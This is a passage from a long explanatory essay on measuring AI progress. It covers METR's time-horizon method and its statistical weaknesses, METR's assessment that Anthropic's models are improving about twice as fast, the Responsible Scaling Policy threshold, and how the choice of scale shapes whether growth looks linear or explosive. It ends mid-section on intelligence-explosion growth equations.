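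Kinniment and colleagues produced that new set, which includes the judgement tasks on which models still do poorly. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

### The ceiling on what the suite can measure

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. In February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

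The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is difficult to estimate because only five tasks in the suite took 16 hours or more. Suppose all five took exactly 20 hours, and a tester estimated a model's horizon from those tasks alone, using a curve with a slope of 1. Solving two of the five would give a horizon of 13 hours, and solving three would give 30 hours, so a single extra success would more than double the result. METR's fitted curve also uses shorter tasks, but when a model solves nearly all of those, they provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%.

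Longer tasks are expensive to add. According to Fithian, METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For a 40-hour task, that is 160 hours of work, or $16,000 at $100 an hour. Thirty such tasks would cost $480,000, and month-long tasks would cost about four times as much. Failures raise the cost further, because METR uses only successful attempts to calculate a task's length. It is also hard to find programmers willing to spend weeks on a project without AI help.

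Timing a month-long task takes at least a month, and the longest time horizon grows by about a fifth each month at the latest pace.

METR often has to estimate task lengths rather than measure them. In the January suite, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. On other tasks, where METR could compare its estimates with measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore take someone four hours or 64.

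### What the tasks cover

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. They leave out most work that involves other people, such as finding out what a client really wants or persuading a colleague to change a plan.

The mix of subjects can matter even within software. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the top models made most of their progress in 2025. Many of the longer ones tested cybersecurity. A developer who trained a model heavily on cybersecurity exercises could have lengthened its horizon without making it much better at ordinary programming.

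METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, how long a question took humans had little relation to whether AI answered it correctly. A horizon isn't very informative there, because a model may fail many short tasks and pass many long ones.

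*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It finds time horizons useful for ranking models, but treats them as summaries of performance on one benchmark. The horizons depend on the kind of problem and on which people supply the human times, and the fitted curve doesn't explain why models fail.

Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate their METR horizons at 80% success, then compared these estimates with horizons from data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. His estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

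Some of that gap may come from converting ECI scores into hours, since Naam didn't have measured METR horizons for these models. The choice of curve probably doesn't explain it, because the alternatives METR has tried mostly lengthen the 80% horizon, which would widen the gap. The messiness of real projects probably explains a good part of the gap. Forecasters who want to know what AI can do inside a company should give more weight to the companies' own data, even though it covers fewer models.

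### When longer tasks are not harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, instead fitted a curve to the data that could be steep in some places and flat in others, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average.

This analysis found almost no rise in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The flat stretch matters most for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the flexible curve is nearly the same as the straight-line version. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better on all 12 measures tested, which is good evidence that the flat stretch is real.

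Fithian and Nguyen then plotted each model's estimated ability directly, leaving human time out of the final step. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of models' relative ability at software tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

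Nobody knows whether longer tasks will follow the same pattern. If difficulty hardly rose between 40 and 400 hours, a slightly better model could go from a horizon of one week to one of ten weeks. If it rose steeply, horizons could stall while models kept improving.

### How much the analysis changes the answer

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined its own statistical choices, after correcting a mistake that had lengthened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The alternatives mostly shortened the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, the top model at the time:

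| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to about 35% shorter |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 30% shorter, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |

All of these fit within the original interval, mainly because it is so wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

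Most of the difference between Opus 4.6's results on public and private tasks came from a handful of research problems that involve optimising something, which suits this model. It succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

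A model's time horizon can also fall when its performance improves, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's real failures on a few very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which stretched it far to the right. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% one. METR (2026) had already reported in January that a model that improves at the hardest tasks can similarly end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

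Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some whose times were overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to include some who were lucky. This would exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models.

Ignoring people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose one engineer finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after six. METR would record the task as taking two hours, although most engineers would need much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures lengthens horizons by 28–47%. If METR's 30% reduction for errors is also right, the two corrections nearly cancel out.

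ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. This raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

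An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but didn't have the data to check this. If so, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

Even a well-measured doubling time describes only past progress. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's January data. The curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

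### Joining different kinds of task

The long-term trend combines scores from tasks that differ in more than length. Models from 2019 and 2020 had horizons of seconds, so their scores come almost entirely from quick questions that require a single decision, while recent models' scores depend on projects with many steps. METR found that dropping the 66 quick tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, but it could test this only on models that can do longer tasks. The test therefore doesn't show that scores from the first few years measure the same ability as later ones.

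A similar problem can arise when testers add much longer tasks and estimate how long they take. Suppose the longest horizon really grows from 12 hours to 24 in eight months. If testers switch to new tasks in that time and overestimate their lengths by a factor of two, they will measure the second horizon as 48 hours. The horizon then seems to double every four months instead of every eight. If testers had overestimated the lengths of both the old and new tasks by the same factor, the measured doubling time would still be eight months.

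Testers can look for such a break by running the same models on both sets, as METR did in January. This works best with models that solve some but not all of the tasks in each set. A model that fails all the new tasks gives no information about how those tasks compare with the old ones.

### Several attributes instead of one

Two tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. One might be repairing a program until it passes a set of tests, and the other making a confusing website easier to use. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of clear two-hour tasks, like the first, and 30% of vague ones, like the second. It would succeed 66% of the time in a test suite where 90% of the tasks are clear, but only 50% of the time in a job where half are. Its time horizon would therefore be shorter in the job than in the suite, even if the time people take on each task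 were measured exactly.

Some researchers therefore propose recording a portfolio of attributes for each task instead of relying on human time alone. A good attribute for forecasting should meet four conditions:

- Researchers can measure or estimate it before any AI can do the task.
- People can judge roughly what it would be for tasks nobody has tested.
- The level that AI can handle changes steadily over the years.
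- It explains most of what makes a task hard for AI.

Human time meets the second and third conditions well, but it is becoming harder to measure and may not meet the fourth. The price of the work seems to meet the conditions less well. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which is built from freelance software jobs, the amount a client paid for a job had little relation to how difficult the job was for AI.

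The portfolio could include the time a person takes with and without AI help, the cost of the work, its value to a client, and how much guidance the AI needs. A forecaster could use these records to find out which attributes predict failure and to adjust for the mix of tasks in a particular job.

The most promising addition is the combined cost of human and AI labour. If an engineer who charges $100 an hour spends ten hours on a project and uses $200 of AI computation, the project costs $1,200. The engineer can use AI agents as usual, so testers don't have to find people willing to work without them. Cost can also measure projects that need several people, and it gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's.

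But the cost of a task falls as AI improves. A year later, the same engineer might finish the project in two hours with $50 of computation, for a total of $250. The measured size of the same project would have fallen by almost four-fifths. To keep the scale fixed, testers could record the costs for one set of tasks in one quarter and keep using those figures for later models. They could build another set the next year and report its results separately.

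A portfolio also needs more data than a single measure. If testers sorted tasks into three levels on each of four attributes, they would have 81 combinations to cover. A suite of 228 tasks would average fewer than three per combination, and the longest and vaguest tasks, which matter most for forecasts, would be the hardest to collect.

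## Research capacity

METR concentrates on software tasks partly because it wants to know how much of AI research an AI could do. Many forecasters consider the capacity for AI research the most important one because it affects all the others. A model that is good at AI research helps people build a successor that is better at drug design, law, forecasting and AI research itself.

The research organisation Forethought describes the hypothesis that automated AI research would start a feedback loop, in which each AI system quickly develops a better one. Sceptics doubt that AI could produce better chips fast enough for this. Forethought replies that better software could make AI much more capable on existing chips. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate takes only months. Even forecasters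 with no interest in AI research have to consider this possibility, since faster AI research would bring forward the dates for every other ability.

### Four measures that come apart

Researchers can measure this capacity in four ways:

- Task scores measure how well an AI does on test problems taken from research.
- Output is how much code or how many papers people and AI produce.
- Researcher speed-up is how many times faster people work with AI than without it.
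- Progress speed-up is how many times faster AI improves than it would without AI's help.

"AI research acceleration" can mean either researcher speed-up or progress speed-up, which can differ severalfold. The table gives 2026 figures for Anthropic. The company supplied those for task scores and output, its staff informally reported the researcher speed-up, and METR estimated the pace of progress.

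| Measure | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Task score | A model made training code run about 52 times as fast |
| Output | Over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 |
| Researcher speed-up | About 12 times |
| Pace of progress | About twice the earlier rate |

The figures have different baselines, but that can't account for a range from 52 down to 2.

### Scores on research tasks

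METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the result shows that a research score means little unless the time limit is reported with it.

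Anthropic has each new model speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The speedup therefore doubled about every 2.7 months. Gains of that size are unlikely in the code that trains Anthropic's main models, because engineers have already spent years making it faster.

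Other tests measure something closer to judgement. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on choosing the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures may overstate Claude's judgement, since people are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments.

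### Code and the share of work that AI leads

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of typing it. The figure is Anthropic's own count, published while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress because it levels off as it nears 100%. Suppose an engineer types 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, so the AI's share is 90%. If the AI's output rises to 4,400 lines, total output grows 4.5-fold, but the share rises only to 98%.

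The volume of code has no such ceiling, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ, but there is no sign that research became five times as productive in three months.

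Quality can fall as volume rises. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed all automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Current agents are far better, but it still matters whether a team would want to keep the code as well as whether it runs. Paper counts have a similar weakness, since a laboratory can double its count by splitting every paper in two.

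In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and depends on what "led" means. If a researcher chooses a question and Claude designs and runs the experiments, a rater could reasonably say that either one led the work.

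Even a perfect estimate of this share wouldn't be enough to calculate how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work without supervision, people could finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, so research would go 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to check all of the AI's work, or if Claude led projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

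### How much faster people work

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up researchers is a randomised trial. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

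METR repeated the trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says these models speed developers up materially, but that the trial's design no longer gives a reliable estimate of how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so all ten take 7.6 hours instead of 10, a saving of 24%. If he keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%.

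Timing individual tasks also fails when developers run several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents and each needs an hour to finish a task, the measured time per task is an hour, although he finishes one every 20 minutes on average.

Measuring speed can also exaggerate AI's value. A researcher who uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, instead of one, is working ten times as fast. But if she needed only one chart, AI saved her 54 minutes, and the other nine charts added little.

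Surveys avoid some of these problems but depend on what people believe. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

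It isn't always clear what staff mean by a number, either. In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict interpretation, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. It described a gain that large as very unlikely at the time.

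### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a true researcher speed-up is larger than the progress speed-up it produces, because AI progress also depends on computing power. A forum post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, estimates that tripling research labour would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. By tripling it means a gain as useful as having every employee run three times faster. The calculation is:

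progress speed-up = software share × [1 + (labour speed-up − 1) × (1 − compute tax)] + hardware share

1.6 = 2/5 × [1 + 2 × 0.75] + 3/5

This makes three assumptions about computing power:

- Better software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress, and more computing power for the other three-fifths.
- AI help doesn't make the supply of computing power grow any faster, since hardware research takes longer to pay off.
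- Researchers lose a quarter of their extra speed because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. This loss is the "compute tax".

The answer is 1.8 with no tax and 1.4 with a 50% tax. The tax should rise as researchers get faster, because more of them will be waiting for the same machines. The post estimates that a tenfold labour speed-up would make progress 3.2 times as fast, which implies a tax of about 39%.

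The post also mentions a simpler rule, that software progress speeds up by the square root of the labour speed-up. Four times the labour would then produce software improvements only twice as fast. The choice matters more as the labour speed-up grows:

| Labour speed-up | Progress with no compute tax | Progress by the post's estimate | Progress by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
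| 10 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

The same arithmetic explains how one company can truthfully quote very different speed-ups. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, they work about 1.6 times as fast overall. Under the post's assumptions, with a 25% tax, AI progress is then 1.2 times as fast. A forecaster who used the tenfold coding figure as the speed-up in AI progress would be badly wrong.

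### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the pace of progress from inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mainly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

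Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

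The main evidence left in the public version is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR dated models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees, so that unreleased models could go on the same timeline as released ones. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

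| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall conclusion | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

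METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex real-world work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

If the pace of progress doubles, the progress speed-up from AI may be less than two, because some of the change may have other causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI then contributes 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

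METR's independence adds some weight to its conclusion. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work. Its staff also hadn't expected the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

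### A threshold at two

Whether the figure is just above or just below two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the policy's threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation could plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks, based on the public version, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

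In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

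No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The main estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule that depends on passing 2 leaves the company a lot of room to decide when it applies.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains the break

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break in late 2025 was a delayed version of the one that reasoning models had brought OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic's trend has been fairly straight since then, as OpenAI's was after its own break.

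Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Each company's rate of improvement seems to have doubled only once. If large-scale reinforcement learning had doubled the pace at OpenAI and automated research had then doubled it again, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate. The arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning could therefore explain Anthropic's doubling without much help from AI in research.

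METR's assessment partly allows for this. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current pace to AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't check whether they rule out reinforcement learning. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but reinforcement learning still could be, because a company can move computation to it from pretraining without making the total grow faster.

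METR's interviews also point to other causes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

It is also uncertain whether progress jumped once, sped up, or both. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Mythos Preview and no change in pace afterwards, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before also fits well. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year and has just risen 29. The next year should bring another 29 points if the whole gain reflects a faster pace, but only 24 if 5 of those points came from a jump.

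Evidence from after the assessment suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the whole explanation. Pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, also began falling faster in 2026, although a backlog of earlier research may account for some of that. Reinforcement learning probably explains a good part of the timing of Anthropic's break, so METR's 80% is much less secure than its finding that the pace has increased.

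If reinforcement learning caused the break, Anthropic's index should keep rising at a steady rate, or slow down as the company runs out of easy gains. If automated research caused it, Anthropic's index should rise faster and faster as the models improve, and OpenAI's should speed up a second time.

### What a doubling requires of researchers

Cotra assumes METR's figures are accurate and calculates the researcher speed-up they imply. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI. She then reverses the square-root rule by squaring the range, which means researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

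She raises this to about 10 because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic used to offset this difficulty by hiring people and buying computing power at a steady rate. A company that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, and its human workforce isn't growing any faster. AI therefore has to provide a growing speed-up to keep progress at the new pace.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. This is a much stronger claim than saying each researcher has ten assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial got even the direction of AI's effect wrong and Cotra's answer depends heavily on her assumptions.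 If AI makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, as METR's 80% implies, and software accounts for two-fifths of progress, the square-root rule gives a researcher speed-up of about 7 before any allowance for harder discoveries.

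## Why the scale decides whether progress looks linear or explosive

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 compares two slopes on an index. It measures a change in the pace of capability only if a point near the top of the index represents as much capability as a point lower down. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI meets this condition. The argument runs as follows:

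- Anyone who says that AI capability is growing exponentially, or speeding up, needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability.
- Test results fix the order of the models but not the distances between them.
- The shape of a progress curve is therefore partly a choice, which researchers make when they choose the scale.

### Chess ratings and winning odds

Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Ignoring draws, a player with a 400-point lead has odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 points every five years:

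| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 15 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program's Elo lead rises in a straight line, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its share of games won levels off. Ord points out that some papers describe progress in computer chess as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, because they measure it in Elo. They could equally have called it exponential if they had used the odds of winning.

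Winning odds are not a perfect measure of chess ability either. The best programs now never lose to people, which makes their odds infinite, but few would call them infinitely better at chess. Top programs mostly draw against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions to separate the stronger from the weaker.

### When one version step exceeds all earlier progress

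METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one version update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

These figures are uncertain, and at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 the gain would be only 25 minutes. Measured by 80% horizons, the step was about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the oddity doesn't depend on this pair of models, because each doubling on an exponential curve adds as much as everything before it. Lewis calculates that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

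The same results look much less dramatic as a percentage of tasks completed. Lewis found that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to completing about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon is 1.3 doublings longer than Opus 4.5's, which corresponds to a gain of about 8 percentage points. Progress also looks less dramatic on the ECI. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 ECI points a year would lengthen horizons sevenfold each year.

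Lewis suggests that AI time horizons grow exponentially because of how the time people need rises with difficulty. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take someone without the training weeks. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, an AI that handles steadily harder tasks will have an exponentially growing time horizon. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this, since the times tend to differ by multiples rather than fixed amounts. But the data also fit the opposite reading, that ability itself grows exponentially and percentage scores understate it.

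### Which claims need equal steps

The claim that time horizons double every four months can be true under any definition of capability, so it does not by itself show that AI is improving exponentially.

Measuring how many months one model lags another requires only a scale that ranks scores in the right order. If an open-weight model reaches in June a score that the leading model reached the previous October, it is eight months behind on that test, and stretching the scale changes neither date.

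### What test results can fix

Sometimes test results don't even show which of two systems is more capable. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post, gives an example from FrontierMath, whose problems come in four tiers. One system might solve 40% of the problems in the lower three tiers and 20% of those in the top tier, while another solves 60% in the lower three and 5% in the top. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to differ in roughly this way, and neither is clearly better at mathematics.

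With enough results, a statistical model can produce equal steps of a kind, by making each step the same change in the odds of success. But the data can't show that these are equal steps in ability. In the simplest form of item response theory:

chance of success = logistic(ability − difficulty) = e^ability / (e^ability + e^difficulty)

If a model has an ability of 2 and a task has a difficulty of 0, the model has an 88% chance of success. We could instead give the model a "strength" of e² ≈ 7.4 and the task a "toughness" of e⁰ = 1, and calculate the chance as 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), which is also 88%. Both versions give the same chance for every model and task, so no test result could support one over the other. But if a model's ability rises by 1 each year, its strength grows about 2.7-fold each year. Elo ratings and winning odds are related in the same way.

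Even if researchers agreed on one of these scales, it would still measure success at answering test questions. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily a thousand times as good at coding.

### How much of the shape is a choice

A sharp break in a trend remains after a smooth change of scale. Suppose an index rises 8 points a year until some day and 16 points a year afterwards. Any smooth stretching of the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after that day by the same number, so the pace still doubles. But stretching the scale can straighten a curve that bends gradually, or make it bend the other way.

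In practice, scores are often too few and too noisy to distinguish a sudden change in trend from a gradual one. The ECI's shift towards reasoning tests may also explain part of its sudden acceleration in 2024. Lewis suspects that time horizons sped up for a similar reason, because models moved from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones at about the same time. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

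### Hours and money

One reply is that some measures do have real units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of measuring time horizons, how much faster people work with AI, and how much profit an AI agent makes. If a forecaster's target is one of these quantities, she can take exponential growth in it literally, whatever that growth implies about intelligence.

Revenue is in real units, but it still doesn't measure ability. Suppose two laboratories discover the same drug a week apart, and the first gets the patent and all the revenue, although the two may be almost equally good at research. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about them directly. But these measures show different trends, since AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while Lewis finds any effect on employment hard to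 discern.

### What people can judge without a unit

People can often tell which of two gaps is larger without being able to measure either. GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent page, and the gap between it and Opus 4.5 is plainly larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That judgement is enough to reject minutes as a linear measure of capability, but not to tell whether progress is now 1.5 times or twice as fast as before.

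Order and rough size are enough for many practical questions, such as which model to buy or whether AI can do a certain job yet. For these, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing models' outputs side by side.

### The precedent of temperature

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so thermometers made with them can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. Neither liquid works at every temperature, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils. Scientists alternately improved their instruments and their theory until they could use thermodynamics to define a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid.

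The history of thermometers shows that a field can start with inconsistent instruments and end with a real unit, but AI researchers are starting from a worse position. The liquids in early thermometers expanded almost linearly, so their readings differed only slightly, whereas some measures of AI show linear progress and others show exponential progress. AI also has few equivalents of the freezing and boiling points of water, which let scientists check one thermometer against another. Lewis sees some hope in scaling laws, which are regular enough to suggest that a theory may be possible.

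### Growth that feeds on itself

The choice of scale also affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Many models of this process use one equation, which Ord examines:

growth rate of A = k × A^r

- A is a measure of AI capability.
- The growth rate is the amount by which A is rising per year.
- k sets the overall pace.
- r sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the level that A has already reached.

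The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and k is 1:

| r | A after 6 months | A after 1 year | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | Slows down |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Straight line |
| ½ | 1.56 | 2.25 | Faster than a line, slower than an exponential |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | Exponential |
| 2 | 2.00 | Infinite | Reaches infinity at a finite date |

If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. As with Solomonoff's model, the infinity isn't meant literally, but the equation can describe the growth well until some limit slows it.

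The value of r depends on the measure. If A grows exponentially, r is 1. The logarithm of A then grows linearly, so measuring the same AI systems on a logarithmic scale would give an r of 0.

### Why the models often measure efficiency

Some researchers avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by making A the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. Efficiency has a natural unit. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Ord's example is a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which AI is already as good at research as a person. It builds on an equation from the economics of research:

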